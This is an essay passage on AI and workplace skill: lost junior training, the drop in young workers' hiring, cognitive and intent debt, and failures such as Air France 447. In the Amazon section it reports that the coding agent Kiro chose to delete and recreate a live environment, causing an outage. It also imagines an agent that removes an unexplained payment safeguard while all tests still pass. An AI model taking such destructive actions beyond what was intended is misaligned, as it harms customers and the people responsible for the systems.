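When an expert leaves, a firm can find a replacement only if somebody has trained one. Much of that training has never appeared in a budget, because beginners learned by doing simple work that somebody had to do anyway. A junior auditor who matches 300 invoices to payments, for example, learns what an ordinary invoice looks like, which she needs to know to recognise an odd one. The client pays for the matching, so the firm gets the training almost free. If an agent matches the invoices, the firm has to find another way to train her and pay for it, even though she may then take her skills to a competitor.

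LeadDev reports that the software company Infobip tried to measure lost learning among its interns by surveying 96 people who had been through a programme that has run since 2022. Interns who took part up to the summer of 2023 rated the growth in their technical skills at 2.50 points on average, compared with 1.56 for those from the winter of 2024 onwards, when AI tools were common. The difference between two particular intakes was much larger. Average growth was 2.89 points in winter 2023, when no interns were heavy users of AI, and 0.69 in summer 2025, when 54% were. Satisfaction with the programme rose over the same years, so its managers would not have noticed a problem from their usual figures.

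Tereza Jurić, who helps run the programme, concluded that AI had removed the struggle through which interns learn. The experiments with programmers and students make this plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. The interns rated themselves, and people who have been programmers for three years may underestimate how much they knew when they started. If growth means the difference between skill at the start and skill now, as the survey's description suggests, the earlier interns also had much longer to improve. Infobip's best example is two interns in the winter 2026 intake who both used AI every day and turned to it first when stuck. The one who questioned everything it produced gained three points, while the one who accepted its code without question gained none. They may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that a firm can give beginners an agent and still train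 them.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

Beginners cannot learn from junior work if nobody hires them to do it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, a US payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect, then compared employment in June 2026 with that in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

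Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The researchers put the gap at 19%, because employment in the exposed occupations stood at 89% of its starting level, about 19% below the 110% it would have reached had it kept pace. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers over 25 and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

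The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more young workers left or were dismissed. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention another study that found tentative signs of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California. But in the payroll data, firms mostly seem to be keeping their experts and hiring fewer people who could succeed them.

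The gap was also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing junior work, but the occupations also differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

### Other explanations for the gap

Critics soon offered other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022 and might have led firms to hire less (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and found that employment of young workers fell by 17.9 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. The fall was 17.8 points after they adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. This is evidence against the interest-rate explanation, as is the fact that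 the gap kept widening after rates peaked. However, the sensitivity figures come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may not capture the effect on office work. A slump in technology hiring is a less likely cause, because the gap remained when the researchers excluded computer jobs and technology firms.

Remote work might also matter, since it may make beginners harder to train and less attractive to hire. Adjusting for it reduced the difference from about 18 points to 15. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounted for much more of the link with AI. The two teams have not resolved their disagreement.

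Education is the most serious difficulty. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points, which is only weak evidence of a gap. In a second sample of firms, it shrank from 19 points to 6 and could have been due to chance. Something other than AI, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic, may have harmed young graduates' prospects. But if AI is best at knowledge that people learn from textbooks, it would affect graduates' jobs most, and adjusting for education would remove part of AI's real effect.

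Some of the decline began before ChatGPT. Employment of young people in exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic compared with other jobs, and has since fallen by about 30 points from its peak. A return to normal would explain the first 13 points, which undid the boom, but not the other 17, which took employment below its 2018 and 2019 level.

The payroll firms also may not represent the country well, because they are larger than average and have more workers in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in a national survey, and the survey figure was too imprecise to rule out zero. SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues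 write in a summary of their paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

Whether the decline in junior hiring lasts matters more for the supply of experts than what caused it. If one in four of an insurer's junior claims handlers stays long enough to become senior, hiring 16 juniors now instead of 20 will give it four new seniors in ten years instead of five. It could recruit the fifth from a competitor, but not if the competitor has cut its own hiring too. Firms may need fewer senior staff by then, or may have found that AI can train them faster. The customer-support workers who learned from an AI assistant's suggestions are an encouraging example, but they learned on the job, which people who aren't hired can't do.

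Payroll data so far show little sign that firms want fewer experienced people. Employment of mid-career and senior workers has grown faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. If this pattern persists, firms will want more of the judgement that people acquire over years at work while giving fewer beginners the chance to acquire it. They may not feel the shortage until today's senior staff retire.

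## How far does the comparison with technical debt hold?

A firm that trains fewer beginners saves money now but may be short of skilled staff when its experts retire. The term "cognitive debt" likens this kind of trade-off to a loan, an idea taken from "technical debt". The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a report on a program for managing short-term investments. He wrote that shipping first-time code is like going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, and enough of it can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

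Many developers now use "technical debt" to mean messy code, but Cunningham meant something narrower. In a video from 2009, transcribed as *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he said he was never in favour of writing code poorly. He wanted programmers to write the best code they could with a partial understanding of the problem, learn from using it, and then rewrite it as if they had known all along. Suppose a team writes a payroll program on the assumption that each employee has one job, then learns that some have two. If the team only adds exceptions instead of rewriting the program, every later change has to work around the old assumption.

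Understanding was therefore part of the metaphor from the start. Cunningham's programmers had learned things that their program did not yet reflect, whereas an agent can produce a program that its users do not fully understand. His team repaid its debt by changing the program to match what they knew, but a team that relies on an agent has to learn what its program does. Tidying the code is not enough, because an agent can reorganise it overnight and leave developers who knew the old layout unable to find things in it.

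### From borrowing to default

A team borrows the time it would have spent understanding its work. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* measures both the time saved and some of the interest. Its 35 participants, who included students, academics and professional developers, wrote one small piece of code by hand and another with an AI chatbot. Then, without advance warning, they had to search both pieces for errors the researchers had planted.

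Writing the code took about 14 and a half minutes on average with the chatbot and nearly 25 without it. Searching it for errors took 2 minutes 33 seconds for code written with the chatbot and 2 minutes 3 seconds for handwritten code. At those averages, a participant would have to search the code about 20 times to lose the ten minutes saved by using the chatbot. But participants also found fewer of the errors in code written with the chatbot (80%, compared with 88.5% in handwritten code), and dealing with a missed error later can take far more than half a minute.

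The delay from using the chatbot looks small here partly because each task involved a single method (a short block of code) and participants searched it for errors soon afterwards. They had also worked with the chatbot's code before searching it. After statistical adjustment, they took 32.5 seconds per error in their own code, 41.6 seconds in code written with the chatbot and 87.2 seconds in code they had never seen. A developer who lets an agent write everything and doesn't read it may be closer to the last figure. The paper cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

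At work, the interest can be slower changes, heavier reviews and longer searches for the cause of a fault. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One source describes how a ten-minute fix becomes a four-hour investigation when nobody understands the system. Another describes developers who spend less time writing and more time reviewing, so the work takes as long as before. These accounts illustrate the effects but do not show how common they are, and the review omits frequencies by design.

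Teams can keep paying interest on technical debt or pay it off. The software writer Martin Fowler gives an invented example in *Technical Debt* (2019). A new feature would take four days in well-organised code but takes six because the code is confusing, so the interest is two days. Tidying the code first would take five days. That isn't worthwhile for one feature, which would take nine days instead of six, but three features would take 17 days instead of 18.

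Tidy code can delay developers as much as messy code if they spend two extra days on each change finding out how it works. In *Fragments* (2026), a series of short posts, Fowler suggests that the cognitive equivalent of messy code is ignorance of the code and the activity it supports. A payroll team might have to learn employment law as well as the program. The team can either spend time learning or accept that each change will take longer.

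How the debt is repaid depends on what is missing. Someone whose skill has faded needs practice, someone who never had it needs training, and a team that doesn't understand its system has to study it. Practitioners in the review recommend walking colleagues through the code or having two developers retype a complicated algorithm and discuss it as they go. Storey adds that, since agents have made code easy to produce, a team could have one rebuild a feature with different tests or a different design, and learn from that.

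However, this kind of repayment doesn't last as well as the kind Fowler describes. Tidied code stays tidy until someone changes it, but a developer who has spent five days studying the code will forget some of it, and may leave.

A team defaults when nobody can safely change or run the system. In his video, Cunningham describes a team that only adds features until all its effort goes into coping with the program. By then, he says, "the interest is total". One practitioner in the review calls the cognitive version a "cognitive meltdown", in which no human could understand the system in any reasonable amount of time. Storey's student team came close to this within about two months. A firm may not notice this kind of default while the system is still running, whereas a lender would soon notice a missed payment.

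### Why good results can hide both kinds of debt

Customers see what a program does, not how hard it is to change. Cunningham wrote in 1992 that immature code may work fine and satisfy the customer completely. Lost understanding is at least as easy to miss. In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 insurance claims a month and makes a mistake in 2% of them. One team catches 80% of the mistakes, while another, whose skills have declined, catches only 30%. Then conditions change, perhaps because the insurer introduces a new policy, and the agent starts making mistakes in 30% of cases.

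| | Agent errs in 2% of cases | Agent errs in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the agent makes | 200 | 3,000 |
| Mistakes missed by staff who catch 80% | 40 | 600 |
| Mistakes missed by staff who catch 30% | 140 | 2,100 |
| Correct claims with staff who catch 80% | 99.6% | 94% |
| Correct claims with staff who catch 30% | 98.6% | 79% |

In normal months, the two teams' results differ by a single percentage point. After the change, they differ by 15 points, although neither team has got any better or worse at checking. The reason is that the number of mistakes missed is:

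missed mistakes = cases × agent's error rate × (1 − share caught)

The staff's skill affects the result in proportion to how often the agent is wrong, so when the agent is nearly always right, even a large loss of skill hardly changes the result.

A manager who audited 200 claims a month would have trouble telling the teams apart. On average, the manager would find about one mistake from the better team and about three from the worse one. But by chance, the manager would find one or none from the worse team in about 23% of months, and two or more from the better team in about 19%.

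The number of corrections could also mislead the manager. The better team corrects 160 of the agent's mistakes each month and the worse team only 60. If one team's corrections fell from 160 to 60 over a few years, the manager might conclude that the agent had improved. A real improvement in the agent can completely hide a decline in the staff's ability to catch mistakes. If the agent's error rate halves from 4% to 2% while the share of mistakes that staff catch falls from 80% to 60%, 80 mistakes get through before and after.

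The example is simplified. People may become more alert when they start seeing mistakes every day, and a firm might stop the agent well before 2,100 wrong claims had gone out. But the new mistakes might be of a kind that staff had never seen, and then even the better team would catch fewer than 80%.

### Code without reasons

Passing tests, like good results, can hide cognitive debt. A test shows that a program gives the expected answer in a particular case, not that anyone knows how it does so. Storey told LeadDev that a team can have clean code with good tests and still carry cognitive debt, because only one member, or none, can still explain the whole system. A developer who writes code by hand, even messy code, has to think about what it should do and forms at least a partial picture of how it works, while someone who accepts tidier code from an agent may form no such picture. A team's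 technical debt can therefore fall while its cognitive debt grows.

Storey adds a third kind, intent debt, and distinguishes the three by where they occur. Technical debt is in the code and makes the system harder to change. Cognitive debt is in people and makes it harder for them to reason about changes. Intent debt is in the records, where the goals, limits and reasons behind a system are missing or out of date, so neither people nor agents can check whether the system still does what it was meant to do.

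Suppose a payroll program delays every payment above €10,000 by a day. The team has technical debt if programmers have copied the rule into six places and must change all six to alter it. It has cognitive debt if nobody on the team knows that the rule exists. It has intent debt if everyone knows about the rule but no record explains that the company's bank asked for it after a fraud. An agent told to speed up payments and update the tests might then remove the delay, and all the tests would pass.

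Storey found an example in her own work on Cognitive Tours, a tool that helps developers record the reasons behind their software. In one evening of AI-assisted work, she made more than 20 sets of changes and recorded none of the reasons. The next day, an AI check found that one of her decisions contradicted an earlier decision record she had never updated. A colleague who joined that day would have read the opposite of what the code did. Storey put off writing the new record for some days, but she could still supply the reason because the decision was hers and recent. She warns in her paper on the three debts that reasons may be impossible to recover later.

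Intent debt and cognitive debt do not always occur together. A team whose members have worked together for ten years may have written down very little and still understand its system well. Storey (2026) compares a missing record to a missing stop sign, which causes trouble when a driver arrives from out of town. A team may also have complete and accurate records, yet fail to understand a system that has become too complicated.

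### Where the comparison breaks down

Teams can take on cognitive debt without realising it, and the same is true of much technical debt, whereas people usually know when they take out a loan. For example, a team that approves an agent's code a little less carefully each month may never decide to understand less. *Technical debt and agile software development practices and processes* (2021) separates intentional from unintentional technical debt, and notes that teams can incur the latter unknowingly. A post on the blog Kitchen Soap discusses whether you can have technical debt without knowing it, since people often recognise a shortcut only in hindsight. Both kinds of debt can also be deliberate. Storey thinks her students were right to concentrate on getting quick feedback on their ideas, even though this created cognitive debt.

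The difference between technical and cognitive debt is clearer when people leave. If all of a company's programmers resigned, its technical debt would stay the same, but its cognitive debt would rise sharply without anyone changing the code. Cognitive debt could fall just as suddenly if the company rehired the person who designed the system. To know its cognitive debt, a company therefore needs to know who works there and what they remember, which it cannot learn from the code.

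Researchers at Google had little success measuring technical debt, even though it is supposed to be the easier kind of debt to measure. *Defining, Measuring, and Managing Technical Debt* (2023) calls it "an entangled human and technical problem". According to DX's *How Google Measures and Manages Tech Debt*, an article in a newsletter about developer productivity, the researchers tried 117 metrics based on logs of engineers' work, and no single metric predicted which engineers would report technical debt. In a passage quoted by the programmer Jimmy Miller, the paper reports that its statistical models explained less than 1% of the variation in engineers' survey answers.

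Google tried to detect three types of technical debt, and one of them, a lack of expertise on teams, overlaps with cognitive debt. The two therefore cannot be cleanly separated by how easily firms can measure them. Some technical debt is visible in the code, though. A program can find duplicated code or a tangled module, but it cannot determine from the code alone whether anyone on the team understands it.

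The size of a financial debt is also known in advance, at least roughly. Fowler points out that developers pay interest on bad code only when they have to work on it, whereas a bank charges interest as time passes. With cognitive debt, even the amount borrowed depends on future tasks. The claims team that caught only 30% of mistakes had a minor problem until the new policy arrived. In this respect, letting understanding lapse is more like cancelling fire insurance than taking out a loan. Someone who cancels loses nothing in most years but a great deal if there is a fire. The insurance comparison is also imperfect, because insurance pays out only after a fire, while understanding a system helps developers make everyday changes faster.

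Better AI could cancel part of the debt without anyone learning anything. If next year's agent can reliably explain and change a billing module that nobody on the team understands, the team will need to understand less of it, and the gap will shrink. In a later instalment of *Fragments* (2026), Fowler says he has seen compelling evidence that language models greatly help people understand old code. *Skills for the future software profession* predicts that agents will hold the knowledge of software engineering and people the knowledge of the organisation. A firm that expects such improvement has some reason to put off repayment, just as a borrower who expects high inflation has less reason to repay a fixed-rate loan early.

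But the firm would depend on the agent being available. If the supplier suspended it, the team would need the understanding it had done without. Missing reasons would also remain a problem. In *The Intent Debt*, the engineer Addy Osmani (2026) calls intent debt the one kind of debt that agents cannot reduce for you. That seems right when the reason was an unrecorded phone call from the bank, though an agent could still help by asking people for their reasons while they remember them. Storey warns that a team that has AI write its explanations may appear to understand its system when it does not, which makes the debt harder to detect.

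Whether AI will reduce technical debt is uncertain. Storey's paper says it may do so by tidying code and writing tests, but in slides for a talk on the same subject, Storey says the question is still unsettled and mentions poor-quality generated code. If the code gets worse, it will also be harder to understand, so technical and cognitive debt could grow together.

### Is "debt" the right word?

The main advantage of the word "debt" is that managers understand it. Cunningham first used the comparison to explain to his boss, at a company that made financial software, why the team should spend time rewriting a program that already worked. In the report of a 2016 seminar on technical debt, Ozkaya, Kruchten and colleagues also call the metaphor an effective way for developers to discuss design trade-offs with other decision makers. A manager may not know what to do with a complaint that the team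 has lost touch with its system, but she can act on a warning that every change will take two extra days until the team spends five days studying it.

Distinguishing cognitive debt from technical debt can also help a team find the right remedy. In *Cognitive Debt*, the newsletter version of her posts, Storey writes that the term "technical debt" makes people think of a property of the code, so they try to fix the problem in the code. If her students had spent a week tidying their code, or had told an agent to tidy it, they might still not have known why they had made their design decisions.

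The word "debt" has also misled people who apply it to code, Schmid (2013) argues in *On the limits of the technical debt metaphor*. He accepts that the metaphor has drawn attention to the subject and made it easier to discuss, but thinks it has to some extent sidetracked research. *On Exactitude in Technical Debt*, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, criticises teams and tools that apply the metaphor literally by converting code quality into a sum of money on a dashboard. A sum for cognitive debt would be even less reliable, because it would depend on what each employee remembers and on tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

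Another problem is that people now apply the debt metaphor to so many things. Practitioners in the review also write about verification debt, epistemic debt and comprehension debt, and researchers had already divided technical debt into 13 types. Fowler says he is "getting a bit bemused by debt metaphor proliferation", although he thinks Storey's three kinds make a fair bit of sense.

Despite its name, cognitive debt also may not always have to be repaid. A firm may never need to understand a prototype that it throws away after a month, for example. Storey reports that some practitioners think developers often don't need the understanding at all, just as managers have always had to trust their teams. She concedes that nobody knows how much cognitive debt is acceptable.

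The comparison is most useful for thinking about Fowler's choice between spending a little extra effort on every change and spending the time once to learn. It is a poor guide to how much knowledge a firm lacks, and a plain description of what staff cannot do works better. A manager can more easily decide what to do about "if the agent were down on payday, nobody here could work out the overtime" than about "we have a lot of cognitive debt in payroll".

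## What have failures and outages revealed?

When a system fails and the people responsible for it cannot cope, automation may have eroded their skills. Other possible causes are that their instruments are wrong, they have far too little time, or nobody ever taught them the task. Skill erosion was part of the problem at AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm whose staff struggled after managers dropped the program that handled clients' fixed assets.

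### Four questions to ask about a failure

Suppose an insurer's claims agent breaks down for a day and most of that day's letters go out late. The claims handlers may have forgotten how to work out a payment. But if the insurer employs a third as many handlers as it did before it had the agent, the letters would have been late however skilled they were. To find out whether lost skill caused such a failure, an investigator has to ask four questions:

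- What went wrong?
- What could the staff not do?
- Could the same people once do it?
- What else explains the damage?

The second question needs a specific answer that somebody can check, such as "they could not calculate the excess on a fire claim". "They relied on the agent too much" describes a habit, not an inability. The third question, which separates skill atrophy from a failure to acquire a skill, is hard to answer without a record of how well people worked before the tool arrived. For the last question, it helps to imagine the same event with fully competent staff. If the damage would have been much the same, lost skill did not cause it, even if the staff had lost some skill.

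Three kinds of event tend to expose what staff cannot do, and each calls for different abilities. When an automatic system becomes unavailable, staff have to do the ordinary job by hand, often with some time to work out how. When a system cannot handle a situation, they may have to do something rare and difficult at once. When somebody has to change a system, they need to understand how that particular system works. A payroll team might be able to calculate wages by hand during an outage but still be unable to change the program's overtime rule.

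### The loss of Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The automation had disengaged in a situation it could not handle, leaving the pilots to fly the plane themselves. Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the sea floor two years later, so investigators could reconstruct the pilots' actions almost second by second.

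According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigators, two copilots were flying the plane at 35,000 feet while the captain rested. Just after 2.10 a.m., ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control. The flight computers also switched to a mode that no longer protected the plane from stalling. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

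One copilot took the controls and raised the nose sharply. Within 11 seconds of the autopilot disconnecting, his colleague noticed that they had lost the speed readings. He then saw that they were climbing and told the first copilot several times to descend. The nose came down somewhat, but the plane kept climbing and slowing. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The one at the controls applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The plane reached about 38,000 feet and then fell, soon at about 10,000 feet a minute. The captain returned after a minute and a half but did not identify the stall either. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

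By then the original fault had long passed. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61 seconds. The BEA simulated the first 49 seconds of the emergency without the pilot's inputs and found that the plane would have rolled gradually to the left but stayed close to its altitude.

The crew did not keep the plane level by hand or carry out the procedure for unreliable speed readings, which tells pilots what nose angle and thrust to set. They also never recognised the stall.

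### What the pilots had learned

The BEA found that neither copilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to use the unreliable-speed procedure there. Both had practised the procedure in a simulator within the previous six months, but they knew the scenario in advance, and the exercise did not include the many warnings that can accompany a real failure. They could not have learned high-altitude manual flying on the job either, because pilots did not do it in normal service. The copilot at the controls had logged 368 flying hours in six months, but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings.

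Stalls are a less clear case. Both copilots had practised responding to an approaching stall, during basic training and again when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320, one in 1998 and the other in 2004. It would be skill atrophy if they had learned this properly and forgotten it by 2009. But the A320 exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, where a plane has more margin before it stalls, and the trainees were expecting the warning. Someone who did well in them might still never have been able to recognise an unexpected stall at 35,000 feet.

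The BEA did not decide between these explanations. It noted that the safety of airliners depended on the assumption that pilots could still recognise a stall years after training, although they hardly ever met one. It wrote that existing training limited pilots' ability to "acquire or maintain" basic flying skills, which covers both skills never learned and skills lost. It also quoted an internal Air France review of earlier events, which had found poor piloting abilities among some long-haul pilots and a "notable loss" of general aeronautical knowledge. The review's findings sound more like atrophy, but they describe Air France's pilots as a group and do not compare any one pilot's flying at different times.

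The copilots' training had also led them to associate shaking of the plane with flying too fast as well as with approaching a stall. An A330 shakes this way only near a stall. The pilot at the controls said he had the impression they were going fast, and at one point he reduced the thrust to idle. More practice of what he had learned would not have corrected that association.

The pilot at the controls may also have misunderstood the plane. In normal mode, an A330's computers prevent it from stalling, and the BEA thought he might have believed that it could not stall at all. His colleague had read out that the mode had changed, but the pilot may not have grasped what that meant, which would be a case of cognitive debt.

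### What else brought the plane down

The cockpit displays made the emergency harder to understand. The computers detected that the speed readings disagreed but showed the pilots no message about it. The flight director, a set of bars that show a pilot how to steer, disappeared and came back several times, and at times indicated a climb. During the stall, the warning stopped whenever the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the data became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have thought he was making things worse.

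The captain had also left for his rest without clearly naming his stand-in, and no rule required airlines to train pairs of copilots to manage a crisis without a captain. Airbus and Air France already knew that the probes could ice up and had decided to replace them. They modified the first plane on 30 May, two days before the crash.

Other crews had faced the same fault and survived. The BEA studied 13 earlier losses of reliable speed readings on A330s and the related A340s. It found no sign that any of these crews had carried out the prescribed procedure, and four did not realise that their speed readings were unreliable. Yet every plane stayed within its safe limits. Crews often doubted the stall warning, and the BEA expected that other pilots would also have failed to react to the first brief warnings on flight 447.

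These comparisons suggest that many pilots lacked part of the skill they needed, but that this alone did not cause a crash. A TAM Airlines flight in 2003 shows how much the pilots' remaining skill mattered. After the plane's probes iced up, both pilots raised the nose hard enough to set off the stall warning several times. But they lowered the nose firmly whenever the warning sounded, and the plane's altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

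A crew used to flying by hand at high altitude would very probably have kept flight 447 level until the airspeed readings returned. Lack of skill was therefore one cause of the crash, along with the probes, the displays, unclear command and the crew's surprise. But the pilots seem never to have had most of that skill in the first place.

French courts have disagreed about who was responsible. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody could prove the mistakes had caused the crash. In May 2026 an appeal court convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Air France was accused of not training its crews for iced probes, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing*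 (2026), and both companies said they would appeal. This accusation also concerns training that pilots never received. A court can decide whether a company failed in its duty without establishing whether anybody had lost a skill.

### Two disputed episodes at Amazon

No official investigator has examined the outages at Amazon in 2025 and 2026 that journalists linked to AI tools, and the company disputes much of the reporting. Engineers appear to have been working on live systems in both episodes, so the outages may offer some evidence of how well staff understood the systems they had to change.

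The earlier one happened in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes to a system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire, a technology news site that covered both sides of the dispute, reported that a senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention, and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

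Amazon called the cause user error, not AI. It said somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions that determines what a person or program can do, and that the same mistake could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customer had enquired about it. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the live systems customers use. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that this event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

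Both accounts of the December interruption could be true. A role with too many permissions would explain how the agent could delete a live system, and the agent's choice of plan would explain why it did. But neither account shows that the engineers lacked skill. They may have been unable to fix the original problem themselves, or they may have known how and used Kiro to save time. Mandatory peer review suggests that Amazon thought a check had been missing, but reviewers also need to know enough to object to a bad change.

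In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from paying or seeing prices. The Fortune article *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises Financial Times and CNBC reporting based on internal documents. An early draft of a document for a meeting about the outages named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back months, but the reference was deleted before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, also wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for using generative AI. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

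Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's statement does not identify the incident, so it may not have been the six-hour failure. Amazon adds that its systems should have limited the effect of the engineer's error. It also denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. This denial may be consistent with Treadwell's note, since a company can slow down risky changes without requiring approval, for example by adding automatic tests.

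An engineer who knew the system well might have noticed that the advice was out of date, which would make this a case of cognitive debt. But an engineer who read the old wiki directly could have made the same mistake without AI. The outdated page was itself a problem, which Storey would call intent debt if it misstated the reasons or limits behind the system. Neither Amazon nor Roytburg reports whether this engineer had once known the system better, or whether a colleague could have given the right answer.

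Roytburg also mentions that Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. No published account names an expert whose departure made a difference, such as someone who knew the wiki was wrong, and the October cuts mostly affected middle managers.

### Four days without a chatbot

Withdrawals should be easier to interpret, because people have to work without the tool and someone can observe them. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten frequent users in South Korea whom the researchers asked to stop using language models for four working days. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. They wrote a total of 200 diary entries when they felt the urge to use a model, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

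The participants found these days frustrating. They underestimated how long tasks would take, and the teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Searching the web felt like hard work after a chatbot that gave them what they wanted in one go. Some were reluctant to ask other people for help because they feared being a burden. One graduate student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor and put off other tasks until the study was over. But participants also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

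Oh and colleagues argue that these difficulties are signs that people had reorganised their work around a tool they expected to have, rather than "skill degradation". This is a reasonable reading of most of the diary entries, because office workers who lost email for four days would also be slow and irritable, even if they could all still write a letter.

All ten participants also said that using language models had held back their skills. The junior developer called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and put this down to copying code back and forth without fully understanding it. An undergraduate said she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and did not think she could. If they were right about themselves, they had probably failed to acquire skills rather than lost them.

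The study cannot show whether the participants or the researchers were right, because nobody tested what the participants could do before they started using language models or during the four days. It may also have missed the tasks that people were least able to do alone. The undergraduate, for example, said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. And since everyone knew the tools would be back on the fifth day, it was sensible to postpone a difficult job, and doing so revealed little about whether they could do it.

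### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

In spring 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Researchers could compare Italian software developers with developers in countries that still had access, using records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The comparison avoids some of the diary study's problems because it covers thousands of developers who had not volunteered for a study.

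An early draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that the output of Italian developers fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. It also found that people in Italy made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. The version that replaced it, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers over 36,000 users instead of about 8,000 and reports a mixed effect. Less experienced developers briefly produced more and better work after the ban, while experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks.

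Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They measured productivity by counting new projects, saved code changes and proposals to add code to a project. By this measure, losing ChatGPT reduced productivity by 6.4%. They found that ChatGPT raised productivity most among less experienced developers, which seems to contradict Kreitmeir and Raschky. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the other study's shorter period, which covered only the four days before the ban and the four days after it began. Developers may finish work already under way in the first few days and feel the loss later.

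Neither result is evidence of skill atrophy. ChatGPT had been available for less than five months when the ban began, which is little time for a professional to forget how to program. The 6.4% fall is also small enough to suggest that most developers just worked more slowly or did a little less. Both results are averages, though, so a few people could have got completely stuck.

Bonabi and colleagues also report that developers' "skill acquisition", measured by their use of programming languages new to them, fell by 8.4% during the ban. But a developer can use a new language with ChatGPT without learning much of it, so the fall might mean that people learned less, or only that they stopped attempting things they could not do alone. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and joining project discussions rose by 9.6%, which fits poorly with the worry that people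 who ask an AI system stop talking to their colleagues.

### Working slowly and not being able to work

To tell whether withdrawing a tool has exposed lost skill, we have to compare people's unaided work with their work before they had it. Suppose ten claims handlers used to process 100 claims a day by hand. The insurer introduces an agent and reduces the team to six, who now process 150. On the day the agent breaks down, the six process 60, which is ten each, the same as before the agent was introduced.

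Suppose an insurer's AI agent breaks down and its six claims handlers have to work without it. Output falls by 60%, which customers will notice, but each handler still processes ten claims, the same as before the agent was introduced. The insurer has too few people, but nobody has become slower at the job. If the six had processed only 36 claims, or six each, they would have been 40% slower than the old team. Skill atrophy might explain this, but the insurer would still have to check whether the rules had become more complicated, whether some of the six had never worked without the agent, and whether the breakdown had also affected their other software.

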